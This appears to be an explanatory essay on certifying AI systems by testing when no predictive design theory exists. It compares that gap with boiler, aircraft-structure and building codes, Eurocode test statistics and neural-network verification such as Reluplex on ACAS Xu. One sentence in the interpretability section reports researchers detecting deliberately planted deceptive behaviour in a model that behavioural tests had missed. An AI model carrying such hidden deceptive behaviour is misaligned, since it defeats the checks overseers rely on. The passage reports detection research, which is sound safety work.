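# Certifying AI systems by testing when no design theory exists

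## What does it mean to certify something nobody can calculate?

Certification is a decision by an accountable body that people may use a product for a stated purpose under stated conditions. Aviation authorities certify aircraft, and inspectors certify boilers. The decision is easiest when the body has a design theory, a model that predicts from the way a product is built how it will behave and fail. Many products have gone into service without a good design theory, and trained AI systems are now among them.

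In *Validating AI driven systems*, an April 2017 thread on a system-safety mailing list, Robert Schaefer (2017) asked what people had done when a new technology exceeded the theory that explains it, and whether exploding boilers, cold fusion or superconduction offered a parallel. Peter Ladkin (2017) replied the next day that these are different kinds of case. He said steam engines, railways and aircraft are established technologies, while cold fusion never became a technology. He grouped neural-network computing with superconduction and gene editing, as novel phenomena that might become technologies, and neural networks have since done so.

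Ladkin described a sequence for the established technologies. At first, people settle each accident locally and tend to ignore it if the victim is unimportant. Then accidents pile up until they worry politicians and hurt the companies involved, and a political and social response develops. This seems right as an account of where regulators come from, but it leaves open what evidence a regulator should accept when nobody can calculate whether a given boiler will burst.

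### A claim, its evidence and its conditions

A certificate needs a claim, evidence for the claim, and the conditions under which the claim holds. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a certificate for AI that separates the three. An authority first sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs over which it applies. A statistical test then puts an upper bound on the system's failure rate within that range. The bound is the claim, the test results are the evidence, and the range of inputs is the condition. A failure rate would mean very little without a stated range, since almost any system is reliable on inputs chosen to suit it. Levy and Perl model their proposal on aviation, where the probability that a critical function such as flight control fails must be no more than one in a billion per working hour.

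Conditions matter so much because the harm happens outside the product. According to Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only airplanes, engines and propellers, and it examines software only as part of a specific function in a specific airplane. This approach is awkward to apply to a general-purpose AI model, because its developer often does not know where customers will deploy it. Bloomfield and Rushby also want the process to end with two separate judgments, one of how safe the system is and one of how confident the evaluators are in that answer. A proof and a week of trials might support the same claim but justify very different levels of confidence.

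### One beam, calculated and tested

In structural engineering, the load effect is the force or stress that loads produce in a structure or part. The resistance is the load it can carry before it fails. The structure or part fails when the load effect exceeds the resistance.

For example, a timber beam might span 4 metres between two walls and carry a floor weighing 3 kilonewtons per metre, or about 300 kilograms on each metre of beam. The relevant load effect is the bending moment at the middle of the span, the turning action that can snap the beam. For an evenly spread load, it equals the load per metre times the span squared, divided by eight, so here it is 3 × 4² / 8 = 6 kilonewton-metres. If the beam is 100 millimetres wide and 200 deep, and its timber breaks at a stress of 24 newtons per square millimetre, beam theory gives the resistance as stress times width times depth squared, divided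 by six, which is 16 kilonewton-metres. The resistance exceeds the load effect, so the beam holds. It would break once the floor load passed 8 kilonewtons per metre.

An engineer can do all this without seeing the beam, and can repeat it for a beam that hasn't been cut yet. Halving the depth to 100 millimetres reduces the resistance to a quarter, 4 kilonewton-metres, so that beam would break under the same floor.

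The other route is to put the beam on two supports and add weight until it snaps. Suppose that happens at 7.5 kilonewtons per metre, a bending moment of 15 kilonewton-metres. The engineer now knows the resistance of that one beam, but the test has destroyed it. To judge the next beam from the same sawmill, the engineer has to test several beams and allow for the chance that the next one is weaker. Engineers have developed cautious strength values and safety factors to do this.

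In practice the two routes mix. The figure of 24 newtons per square millimetre came from breaking timber, since nobody derives it from the chemistry of wood. A theory can therefore be full of measured numbers and still count as a design theory, provided that a modest set of measurements is enough to predict how untested products will behave, including the ones that will fail.

### What a trained model is

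*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes how a neural network computes. The network consists of layers of nodes, each holding a number. Each node multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds the results and a constant called a bias, and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With ReLU, each layer is V = ReLU(W × V_previous + B), where W holds the weights and B the biases.

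The smallest example has one input x and two hidden nodes. One node computes max(0, x), the other computes max(0, −x), and the output is the first value minus the second. Anybody can derive this network's behaviour from its weights by checking two cases, positive x and negative x, which show that the network always returns its input.

In a real model, a training program sets the weights, not a programmer. The weights begin as random numbers. The program repeatedly measures the model's error on a set of examples and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts it, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

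The common term "black box" is a little misleading for such models. As Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) stress in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, the developers can see everything: the architecture, the data, the training objective, the update rule, and every weight at every step. The paper attributes the difficulty to complexity, since these known ingredients interact in nonlinear, high-dimensional ways.

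In a narrow sense, the behaviour does follow from the weights, since anyone can feed in an input, do the arithmetic and read off the output. But that is a test of a single input. The model has no counterpart to the 16 kilonewton-metres, a manageable calculation that covers inputs nobody has run and identifies the ones where the model goes wrong. Going through the cases by hand, as with the two-node example, quickly becomes impractical. Each ReLU can be on or off, so every extra node can double the number of cases, and 300 nodes allow up to 2^300, a 91-digit number.

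Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) describe two further difficulties in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*. First, neurons do not have clear meanings as a program's variables do, so methods for testing software do not transfer neatly. Second, many of the properties people want, such as fairness, lack a formal specification. It is clear whether a beam has snapped, but for much AI behaviour nobody has defined what counts as failure, and a calculation could not supply that definition even in principle.

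Ordinary software is also too complicated to test exhaustively. Yet according to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that the software meets its safety requirements. The industry achieves this with fairly elementary methods, mostly code review, automated code analysis and testing, with very little formal proof. These methods work because the engineers largely understand how the implementation behaves in every circumstance, so a test confirms what they already have reason to expect. Bloomfield and Rushby write that such understanding is "seldom feasible for learned behaviours." Without it, the remaining methods are random testing, robustness checks and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. They think these methods provide very low confidence.

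They acknowledge a limit to this argument. Aircraft software still contributes to crashes when its requirements are wrong. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. Even a perfect design theory for neural networks would not fix wrong requirements.

### How far formal verification reaches

Formal verification is the nearest thing AI has to the beam calculation. It is an attempt to prove, without sampling, that a property holds for every input in a stated range. Katz and colleagues did this for an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The prototype used 45 networks of 300 ReLU nodes each. Their program, Reluplex, represents a network as linear equations plus an on-or-off rule for each node, then searches for an input that breaks the desired property. It allows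 some of the on-or-off rules to be violated temporarily, fixes the violations as it goes, and splits the problem into separate cases only when it has to. If the search finishes without finding such an input, the property is proved.

In this way they proved, for example, that certain networks always output "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. They also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly in every case.

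The field has advanced since then, though perhaps less than one would hope. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still includes the ACAS Xu networks among its benchmarks. Checks that originally took anywhere from seconds to days now have a time limit of 116 seconds each. The competition also includes an image classifier with 138 million parameters (weights and biases). Levy and Perl put the size limit for exact methods at a few thousand neurons, but the inclusion of this classifier suggests that the limit depends heavily on the property being checked. The check on the classifier is whether altering the pixels of a given image within set bounds can change its label, which does not prove that the classifier recognises what the image shows.

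In other benchmarks, the designers shrink the network so that the tools can handle it. The competition's vision transformers, which share their basic architecture with today's language models, have two or three layers and classify only about 60% of their test images correctly. In the competition's benchmark for chatbot safety, the tools verify a small classifier with 128 hidden nodes, but the proof does not cover the separate language model that first turns each sentence into numbers. Even on image networks trained specifically to make proofs easier, the verifier that won the competition left 2,994 of 60,000 checks undecided after 1,000 seconds each. Ladner and colleagues still call the verification of neural networks an open problem.

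A successful proof may also establish less than it appears to. The ACAS Xu theorems concern one network giving one piece of advice, but a collision depends on many pieces of advice and on how the aircraft responds to them. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked the networks and the aircraft's motion together. They favoured the system by assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows advice instantly, and an intruder that flies in a straight line. They worked backwards from all possible collisions in a version of the system that rounds its inputs, and usually found an unsafe case in less than a minute. The original networks failed in the same situations. In one of them, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path and the system turned it back into that path.

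Random simulation did much worse at finding these cases. When both aircraft flew at the same altitude, a batch of 1.5 million simulated encounters included 17 unsafe ones on average. When their vertical separation was changing, most batches included none. Bak and Tran did prove the rounded version safe, provided the aircraft flew at 1,000 feet per second or more. The theorems Katz and colleagues proved are still true, but they cover the advice the system gives, not whether aircraft collide, which is what anyone would want certified.

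ACAS Xu is also an easy case because its networks compress a large table of advice that engineers had computed from an explicit model of aircraft encounters. The networks can be compared with that table, whereas no such table exists for a chatbot.

### What interpretability can predict

A different approach, called mechanistic interpretability, is to work out what a trained network is doing inside. Researchers look for features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to some concept, and for circuits, which are groups of components that together carry out a task. In their survey, Barez and colleagues credit the field with successes. In one, researchers used a model's internal activity to detect deliberately planted deceptive behaviour that standard behavioural tests had missed.

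Predicting failure requires more than that, because the explanation has to be complete. Barez and colleagues describe research on small networks trained on operations from group theory, a branch of algebra. One team published an explanation of the learned algorithm in 2023, another argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and offered an alternative, and a third showed in 2025 that both were incomplete. Barez and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report that they found no deception circuit among the components they examined, not that none exists, which is the claim a certifier would need.

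*AlgZoo* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of models that perform simple algorithmic tasks and have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32. By comparison, each ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, and current language models have billions. So people can currently prove properties of larger networks than they can understand, because a verifier can establish a property without anyone knowing how the network works, as long as somebody can write that property down.

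### Some theory, and too little

Simon and colleagues argue that a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging. Their evidence includes learning problems that researchers can solve exactly and simple laws that relate a model's average performance to its size and training data. They also point out that working technology often comes before the theory that explains it. Steam engines helped to motivate thermodynamics, and builders developed airplanes largely by trial and error before aerodynamics matured. Of Schaefer's three parallels, the boiler looks closest to AI, because boilers were in daily use while the science behind them was still developing.

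The emerging theory is hard to use for certification because it predicts coarse aggregate statistics. Its proponents say they prioritize accurate predictions of the average case over guarantees about the worst case. A theory of timber that precisely predicted the average strength of a sawmill's output, but not the spread, would be a proper theory. An engineer still could not use it to approve a floor, because floors fail at the weak beam. Developers are in much the same position when they can forecast a larger model's average error before training it but cannot list the requests on which it will do something harmful.

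## How do engineering codes admit what their rules do not cover?

Professional bodies write many engineering codes, and governments then adopt them as law. A code consists mostly of rules for calculating things such as how thick a steel plate must be to hold a given pressure. Most codes also contain a clause for designs that the rules don't fit. These clauses vary in how much testing they require and in who must accept the results. A similar clause for AI would have to specify both.

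### Boilers and pressure vessels

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) appointed a committee in 1911 to write rules that states and cities could adopt for steam boilers and other pressure vessels. ASME's *Rules for Construction of Unfired Pressure Vessels* (1944), the 1943 edition of its code for tanks that hold pressure without a fire under them, shows where the code relied on testing instead of calculation.

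Many such tanks have a curved end, called a dished head. For a head shaped like part of a sphere, with the pressure on its hollow side, the code gives the minimum thickness as 5PL / 6SE, where P is the pressure, L is the radius of the curve, S is the stress the code allows in the metal, and E is the strength of the weakest joint as a fraction of the plate's own strength. With a pressure of 200 pounds per square inch, a radius of 40 inches, an allowed stress of 11,000 pounds per square inch and no joints, the plate must be at least 0.61 inches thick. But if the head has a reversed flange (a rim that turns the other way), the maker can use it only by meeting the requirements of a separate clause, U-51.

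Clause U-51 applies where the code has no rule and it is "impossible to calculate with a reasonable degree of accuracy" how strong the vessel or part is. The manufacturer must then build a full-sized sample and test it under water pressure, following a standard procedure, to find the highest working pressure the code will allow. This is a prototype test, in which engineers test one full-size example of a design, often until it fails, and apply the result to later copies. The committee may also prescribe some other test.

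The code for power boilers has almost the same sentence in clause PG-100, which the Wisconsin Legislature reproduces alongside the state's own rules. For pressure vessels, the modern successor to U-51 is clause UG-101. The text from the Wisconsin Legislature (2010) has a general provision for parts whose strength nobody can compute "with a satisfactory assurance of safety", and it refers makers to procedures for setting a working pressure. The practice is still current, and *Equivalent Safety Evaluation of the 2021 Edition* (Lower, Oland and Rose, 2022) covers it for both boilers and pressure vessels. It uses ASME's term, "proof testing", which is a little confusing because elsewhere a proof load usually means an overload on the same item that will go into service.

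U-51 and PG-100 let a maker rely on experiment only when there is no rule and no reasonable calculation. A maker who dislikes a formula's result therefore can't use either clause to seek a more favorable thickness by experiment.

The code has a looser provision for smaller gaps. Where it lacks complete details, the manufacturer must supply details as safe as those the rules would have given, and an inspector decides whether they are. The 2010 edition adds that nobody should treat a practice as forbidden merely because the code omits it, though engineering judgment may never override a mandatory rule. In effect, the inspector can accept a new detail by comparing it with familiar ones, but a part whose strength is unknown has to go through the test.

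ASME separates writing rules from approving products. Its committee interprets the code but does not approve or endorse particular designs. Under the boiler code, a manufacturer needs a certificate of authorization from ASME before using its stamp, and signs a data report for each boiler, which an inspector countersigns to confirm that the work follows the code. According to the Wisconsin Legislature, the inspector must have passed a written examination and must work for a US state or city, a Canadian province, or an insurance company licensed to insure boilers. Insurers have a stake in the inspection because they lose money when boilers they cover burst.

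### Aircraft structure

Section 25.307 of the US federal aviation regulations, in the current text on eCFR, lets airliner manufacturers rely on structural analysis only for the kind of structure where "experience has shown this method to be reliable." In all other cases the manufacturer must test. Even a reasonable calculation is not enough unless the method has a record of success on similar structures.

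The structure must withstand two levels of load. The limit load is the greatest load engineers expect in service, and the structure must carry it without harmful permanent deformation. The ultimate load is normally 1.5 times as large, and the structure must hold it for at least three seconds without failing. The same principle applies to the loads as to the strength. The manufacturer must validate its method of estimating loads with measurements in flight, unless that method has proved reliable.

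The FAA's *Proof of Structure* (2014), the guidance that accompanies the rule, sorts structures by how much they differ from those engineers have already tested. "New" structure uses significantly different materials or design concepts, or behaves in ways that existing analysis doesn't predict well. It typically needs tests to both limit and ultimate load. "Similar new" structure resembles a tested design and typically needs some additional testing. "Derivative" structure is nearly identical to the structure engineers used to validate the analysis, and earlier tests may be enough.

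For example, a manufacturer might make an airplane heavier, thicken some parts and enlarge the fasteners to match, but keep the materials and layout. The FAA could accept the revised analysis without further tests. If the manufacturer also changes the rib spacing and has to rework its computer model extensively, more testing may be necessary. In either case, the manufacturer must justify the category it claims by comparing the new structure's loads, stresses, materials and geometry with those of the earlier one.

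This approach seems to suit AI better than the boiler clause does, since developers often release modified versions of models they have already tested. But the justification is harder for AI. An aircraft engineer knows that rib spacing affects how a wing carries load, while nobody has an equally good list of the differences that matter when a developer retrains a model.

The FAA's approach leaves room for argument about how much testing is enough. When the FAA revised the rule, it proposed tests to load levels "sufficient to verify structural behavior up to" the required loads. One commenter objected that a manufacturer could test to 10% of the limit load and claim to comply. The FAA replied in the Federal Register (2014) that "up to" describes the loads for which the manufacturer must verify the structure, not the load applied in the test. Manufacturers normally have to test to ultimate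 load, but the FAA may accept less when relevant earlier tests support the analysis. The FAA kept the wording, so its engineers must judge how much testing is enough in each case.

A manufacturer can also rely on tests alone, either because no reliable analysis exists or by choice. The FAA considers this impractical for most structures, because the tests would have to cover every critical load. Relying on tests alone can also require a higher test load, because the specimen might be stronger than the parts that go into service. For a metal part that carries flight loads along a single path, with nothing to take over if it breaks, the manufacturer can allow for this by multiplying the test loads by 1.15, which brings the ultimate test to 1.5 × 1.15 = 1.725 times the limit load. Structures with several load paths don't need this correction.

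When a manufacturer has an analysis, the FAA wants an investigation whenever the test results disagree with the predictions, even if the structure passed. If a wing holds the ultimate load but bends differently from the calculation, the engineers misunderstand something, and they were going to use the same calculation for load cases they never tested. AI developers mostly lack this check because they seldom have a detailed prediction to compare with the result.

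### Buildings in the United States

The International Building Code is a model code that US states and cities adopt, often with changes. Its clause 104.11 allows materials, designs and methods that the code does not prescribe. Under the 2015 wording, which SBC Industry's *Alternative materials and Research reports* reproduces, the building official must approve an alternative if it complies with the intent of the code and is "not less than the equivalent" of what the code prescribes for the same purpose, in qualities including strength, fire resistance and durability. The clause is numbered 104.2.3 in the 2024 edition, as the International Code Council's *2024 International Building Code Errata* (2024) shows.

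With this comparison, the official does not have to decide how safe a wall should be in absolute terms, but there must be a familiar product to compare it with. There are plenty of these for a new kind of wall, but it is much less clear what a general-purpose chatbot should be equivalent to.

The official also controls the evidence. According to *2024 IBC Update* from WABO, the association of building officials in Washington state, the applicant uses the test method specified by the code or a recognised standard. If none exists, the official must approve the procedure. The tester must always be acceptable to the official, who can also require the owner to supply a technical opinion and report. The code also has a load-test provision much like the boiler clause. If approved engineering analysis cannot handle a form of construction, the builder must load-test it before using it in a building.

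This is a lot to ask of a local official who may never have seen the material before. In practice, the ICC Evaluation Service (ICC-ES) does much of the work. It is part of the International Code Council, which publishes the building code, and it writes documents called acceptance criteria, each for one type of product. According to the Council, these specify how to sample the product, which tests to run and what quality requirements the maker must meet. ICC-ES then evaluates the results and summarises them in a report that any official can consult. The official still makes the decision, but does not have to devise a test programme for every unfamiliar product.

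### A wall from a printer

3D-printed concrete walls have recently gone through this process. A large printer lays down a special concrete mix in layers. In the product that STRUCTURE magazine's *3-D Printed Concrete Walls* describes, these layers form the two outer shells of the wall. As of 2020, the building code had no provisions for this method. An engineer who knew the strength of the mix would still have had to find out how well each layer sticks to the next, which matters much less when a builder pours concrete into a mould.

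On the authority of clause 104.11, ICC-ES staff wrote acceptance criteria for the walls, AC509, together with a company that wanted to sell the walls. The International Code Council's *Keeping pace with advances in 3D automated construction technology* describes the company only as "a leading 3D construction company." At that stage the work covered only the walls of one-storey, single-unit homes.

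According to gb&d magazine, the criteria specify tests for the material properties and durability of the concrete, and for the structural performance and fire resistance of the walls. The maker must also meet quality control requirements. Testing the walls as well as the concrete makes sense, since a strong mix can still make a weak wall if the layers separate.

The limits widened as more companies applied. In February 2021, Black Buffalo 3D (2021), a seller of construction printers, announced that it had worked with ICC-ES to extend AC509 to multi-storey buildings. It later became the first company to receive an evaluation report under the criteria. According to Pro Builder's *Black Buffalo receives full code approval for 3D Construction-structural walls* (2022), the approval covers walls up to 40 feet high, including load-bearing walls and walls that resist sideways forces. It applies to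 the company's own printers and concrete mix, so anyone using a different mix in the same printer would need new evidence.

"Full code approval" overstates what the company had obtained. Officials tend to accept an evaluation report as evidence, but under clause 104.11 the building official in each place must still give approval.

A third company, the printing firm ICON, then helped shape the tests. It had its own wall system evaluated in 2023, and in *ICON Sets Standard and Receives Acceptance Criteria for 3D Printed Walls*, Bauguess (2023) writes for the company that it "led modifications" to AC509. So at least three applicants helped write or revise the criteria by which ICC-ES would judge them. This is reasonable, since hardly anyone else knew how the material behaved in the early years. The risk is that a company will suggest tests for the weaknesses it knows about, and perhaps the ones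 it has already fixed. ICC-ES staff can push back, but they depend partly on the applicants for their knowledge. AI developers and the people who evaluate their models are in much the same position.

Outsiders need to read the criteria to check them, but the August 2023 version of the International Code Council's *AC509 3D Automated Construction Technology For 3D Concrete Walls* (2023) cost $1,000 to download, even for members, according to its listing.

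The usual remedy is to eventually replace the criteria with a standard from a broader committee. The International Code Council appointed such a committee in September 2023 because the industry had no consensus standard for the printing material, the structural design of the walls or their connections to floors. The third draft of the council's *ICC 1150 Automated Construction Technology for 3D Printing Walls Standard* (2025) is partly based on AC509. If officials adopt the standard, printed walls will have their own rules instead of being treated as an exception, and some of those rules will have come from the early test programmes.

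### The European version

The European Union has a more formal process for construction products that its harmonised standards don't cover, or don't cover fully. The manufacturer applies to a Technical Assessment Body, an organisation designated by a member state. If no suitable test programme exists, the Technical Assessment Bodies jointly draw one up and adopt it as a European Assessment Document. It states the intended use, the properties that matter for that use, how to measure them, and which checks are required in the factory. The body that received the application then assesses the product and issues a European Technical Assessment. The manufacturer can then declare the product's performance and apply the CE mark, which allows sale throughout the EU.

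The current EU Construction Products Regulation (2024/3110), most of which has applied since January 2026, keeps this route. The main difference from the American route is that the assessment records how the product performed, for instance how long a panel resisted fire, while national building rules determine how much fire resistance a particular building needs. A product can therefore have a valid assessment and still be unsuitable for a given tower block. An AI evaluator could likewise publish measured failure rates and leave each regulator to decide what rate a hospital or a bank may accept.

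### Keeping later copies like the sample

Boiler makers get permission for a defined working pressure, aircraft manufacturers for a defined set of loads, and printing companies for a defined type and height of wall. The permission is based on tests, and people other than the designer accept the test plan and judge the results. These judges vary in independence. A boiler inspector works for a government or an insurer, while the FAA delegates some of its work to designees, who may be employees of the manufacturer.

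Even an honestly conducted test shows only how the sample performed, so all these routes include some control of later production. For boilers, the main check is a pressure test on every finished unit. Under clause PG-99, the manufacturer gradually raises the water pressure to at least 1.5 times the allowed working pressure, then may lower it to the working pressure while somebody examines the boiler closely. This proof load can catch a bad weld that the original sample did not have.

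In Europe the corresponding term is factory production control, a permanent system of checks that the manufacturer runs on materials, equipment and finished goods. For products whose failure would be serious, an outside body inspects the factory at the start and continues to inspect it afterwards. Printed walls complicate this because the mix comes from a factory but the wall is printed on a building site. The weather and the crew can affect the wall there, so checks at the mixing plant alone would miss much of what could go wrong.

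The FAA's rule on castings can remove the need for an extra safety margin when manufacturers control production closely. Foundries make castings by pouring molten metal into a mould, and hidden pores or cracks can make one copy weaker than the next. To allow for this variation, manufacturers of critical castings have traditionally had to multiply the design load by a casting factor of at least 1.25. Under the 2014 rule, they can use a factor of 1.0, which adds no margin, if they show that the strength of their castings varies no more than that of comparable wrought metal, which a mill has rolled or forged.

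A manufacturer can replace a 25% margin with good evidence that its castings are consistent. It must first qualify the casting process and test one casting to limit and ultimate load. It must then inspect the whole surface and the important internal areas of every casting, and keep testing small pieces of metal, including some cut from the critical areas of production castings. One commenter thought that foundries had not improved enough to justify the lower casting factor, but the FAA kept it because it concluded that the additional checks maintain the same level of safety.

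None of these checks covers what happens to a product once it is in use. The 1943 pressure vessel code addresses one such case. If a vessel will hold a corrosive substance that nobody has experience with, the code recommends frequent inspections until the owner has established how fast the metal corrodes. The owner should then use that rate to schedule later inspections and estimate how long the vessel can safely stay in service.

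## How do a few tests become a design value?

Six specimens of a new product will usually break at six different loads, but an engineer needs one strength figure that is safe for untested copies. In Europe, the standard procedure for getting that figure is in EN 1990, which sets the general principles for the Eurocodes, Europe's common rules for structural design. BSI's *EN 1990:2002* (2002), the British publication of the first edition, gives the procedure in Annex D, "Design assisted by testing".

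A second edition is now replacing the first. In BSI's *Eurocode — Basis of structural and geotechnical design* (2026), which includes the second edition's first amendment, Annex D keeps almost the same headings and remains guidance that each country may choose to apply. The amendment mainly adds rules for particular structures, such as towers and silos. A March 2024 draft of the amendment by the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), *Eurocode* (2026), lists 28 sets of changes, none of them to Annex D. However, a new note elsewhere refers engineers to the annex for working out material properties from tests. In Britain the 2002 edition remains the normal standard until March 2028.

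The annex starts with a plan, in which the engineer and the laboratory agree on the purpose of the tests, the choice of specimens, the loading, and conditions such as temperature and humidity, and write down what they expect to happen. If they are seriously unsure how the part will fail, they should run pilot tests first, because the same part can fail in several quite different ways.

### A strength that 95% of specimens exceed

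From the results, the engineer works out a characteristic value. This is a cautious value of a property, and for strength it is usually one that only 5% of specimens fall below. The formula is

characteristic value = m × (1 − k × V)

where m is the average of the test results and V is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the average. The factor k sets how far below the average the engineer has to go.

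Suppose first that the engineer has tested enough specimens to know the average and the scatter with certainty. If strengths follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), 5% of them lie more than 1.64 standard deviations below the average, so k is 1.64. With an average of 100 and a scatter of 10%, the characteristic value is 100 × (1 − 1.64 × 0.10), or about 84.

One problem with having only a few tests is that the sample average can differ from the true average. If the strengths have variance σ², the average of n results has variance σ²/n. The next specimen, the one that will go into a building, varies around the true average with variance σ². The gap between that specimen and the sample average therefore has variance σ² × (1 + 1/n), so the engineer has to multiply k by √(1 + 1/n).

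The second problem is that the engineer also has to estimate the scatter, and a small sample often makes it look too small. Three specimens will show less than half the true standard deviation about 22% of the time, and six specimens about 6% of the time. Student's t distribution, which statisticians use for small samples, allows for this. It looks like a bell curve with fatter tails, and the tails get fatter as the sample gets smaller. Putting both corrections together gives

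k = t × √(1 + 1/n)

where t is the 5% point of Student's distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For three tests, t is 2.92 and the square root is 1.155, so k is 3.37. For six tests k is 2.18, and for thirty it is 1.73. These are the values in the annex's table.

If the average is 100 and the measured scatter is 10% each time, three tests give a characteristic value of 66, six give 78, and thirty give 83. Going from three tests to six therefore adds about 12 points, while the next twenty-four tests add less than 5. Most of the loss with three tests comes from not knowing the true scatter, since the square root alone would raise k by only 15%, from 1.64 to 1.89.

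None of these values is guaranteed to be low enough. According to a note in the annex, the results almost match those of classical statistics at a 75% confidence level. At that level, one test programme in four would produce a characteristic value above the true 5% point.

### Borrowing knowledge of the scatter

Engineers often know roughly how much a material varies before they test a new product made from it. If they can take the scatter from earlier tests, they no longer need Student's t, and k is 1.64 × √(1 + 1/n). Three tests with a scatter of 10% then give 81 instead of 66, and a single test gives 77. Without earlier knowledge, a single test gives no value, because one result has no scatter to measure.

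The earlier tests must come from comparable situations, and the annex leaves engineers to judge what is comparable. It also recommends using a deliberately high estimate of the scatter rather than the small sample's own figure. For example, an engineer with three results might assume a scatter of 15% when the sample shows 10%. The characteristic value would be 72, still higher than the 66 obtained from the sample alone.

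To guard against lucky samples, the annex also sets the scatter at no less than 10% if the engineer has no earlier knowledge of it. Three specimens that break at 99, 100 and 101 have a measured scatter of 1%, for which the formula would give a characteristic value of 97. The 10% minimum lowers that value to 66.

### From the characteristic value to the design value

One specimen in twenty is weaker than the characteristic value, which is too many for a floor. So the engineer divides by a partial factor, a number applied to one load or one strength to cover its own uncertainty. The full formula is

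design value = η × (m / γ) × (1 − k × V)

where γ is the partial factor and η is a conversion factor. The conversion factor covers known differences between the test and the real structure. Timber, for instance, carries less over many years than it does in a test that lasts a few minutes.

Engineers take the partial factor from the Eurocode for the material, provided their tests are similar enough to the situations where that factor is normally used. *Pathways to Adjust Partial Safety Factors for the Design of Steel-Reinforced Concrete Structures* (Feiri, Lux and colleagues, 2026) gives the current factors for normal design as 1.5 for concrete and 1.15 for reinforcing steel. With a conversion factor of 1, dividing a characteristic value of 78 by the partial factor gives a design value of 52 with the concrete factor and about 68 with the steel factor.

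Separate factors for each load and material are fairly recent. *Analysis of partial safety factor method based on reliability analysis* (Salehi, 2019) dates Europe's first probability-based design code to 1964. That code covered concrete structures and introduced a partial factor for each quantity in the design. The idea was to relate each factor to the uncertainty it covers, which requires a common measure of how safe the finished structure is.

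### The reliability index

That measure is the reliability index, β, which is higher when failure is less likely. It is based on the margin, which is the resistance minus the load effect and reaches zero at the point of failure. If the margin is normally distributed, β is its average divided by its standard deviation, or the number of standard deviations between the average structure and failure. An index of 2.3 corresponds to a failure probability of 1 in 100, and an index of 4.75 to 1 in a million.

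For an ordinary structural member, the 2002 edition sets a target of 3.8 over 50 years, a nominal failure probability of about 7 in 100,000. The target for a single year is 4.7, or a little over 1 in a million. The two targets are consistent when the main uncertainty is a load whose yearly maximum is independent from one year to the next, because the yearly probability added up over 50 years is almost equal to the 50-year probability.

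A laboratory that tests floor panels does not know what loads they will carry, so the code uses the target of 3.8 to set separate margins for resistance and load effect. The engineer takes a resistance 0.8 × 3.8 = 3.04 standard deviations below its average and a load effect 0.7 × 3.8 = 2.66 standard deviations above its average, and checks that the resistance is still larger.

For example, if the resistance averages 100 and both the resistance and the load effect have a standard deviation of 10, the design resistance is 100 − 30.4 = 69.6. The average load effect can then be as high as 69.6 − 26.6 = 43. At that load, the margin averages 57 with a standard deviation of 14.1, so the index is 4.0. The split is therefore slightly cautious, as long as neither side's scatter is much larger than the other's. In return, people can test strengths and measure loads separately.

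### The direct route

The annex also allows the engineer to skip the characteristic value and partial factor, and estimate the design value directly from the tests. The formula has the same form, but k is now chosen to estimate the strength that only about 0.1% of specimens fall below. With unlimited tests, k is the 3.04 from the split above. With few tests it is much larger, because Student's t distribution has far more probability in its extreme tail than a bell curve.

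The two routes are easiest to compare with a partial factor of 1.2, because they then agree when the number of tests is unlimited. The average is again 100, the measured scatter is 10%, and the engineer has no earlier knowledge of it.

| Tests | Characteristic value | Characteristic value ÷ 1.2 | Direct design value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66 | 55 | not available |
| 4 | 74 | 61 | below zero |
| 6 | 78 | 65 | 36 |
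| 10 | 81 | 67 | 55 |
| 30 | 83 | 69 | 66 |
| Unlimited | 84 | 70 | 70 |

With four tests, k is 11.4, so the direct route gives a negative strength and the engineer cannot use the product. With six tests, it gives a little over half of what the other route gives. Nearly all of this shortfall again comes from not knowing the scatter. If the engineer could take the 10% scatter from earlier tests, six specimens would give a direct design value of 67.

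The direct route shows more clearly how little six tests can establish on their own. The partial factor stays the same however few specimens are tested, so an engineer who uses it assumes that the new product's weakest copies resemble those of products already in use. That assumption is reasonable for another grade of steel, but harder to defend for an unfamiliar material, and harder still for AI behaviour, where nobody has a comparable record. The annex generally recommends the partial factor route, but only where the factor comes from the normal design procedure.

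### Aircraft composites

Aircraft engineers have the same problem with composites, such as carbon fibres set in resin, and use two kinds of design value. At least 99% of the material should be stronger than an A-basis value, and at least 90% should be stronger than a B-basis value. Both are calculated with 95% confidence, so no more than one test programme in twenty should produce a value that is too high. US rules for airliners require the 99% level where the failure of a single member would destroy the component's structural integrity, and accept the 90% level where other members can take over the load.

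With a normal distribution, an average of 100 and a measured scatter of 10%, six specimens give a B-basis value of about 70 and an A-basis value of about 49. Thirty specimens give 82 and 69. With six tests, the B-basis value is lower than the Eurocode's characteristic value of 78, even though it allows twice as many weak specimens, because it requires higher confidence. With thirty tests, the two are almost equal. Neither the A-basis nor the B-basis value includes a margin for the loads, which comes separately from designing for the ultimate load.

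### How committees choose the factors

A code committee can calibrate a partial factor by choosing it so that typical structures come out close to the target index. For resistance, Feiri and colleagues describe the formula in the new European concrete code:

γ = exp(0.8 × 3.8 × V) / μ

Here V is the scatter of the whole resistance, and μ is the ratio of the average real resistance to the value engineers use in their calculations. The formula assumes a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the strength follows a bell curve.

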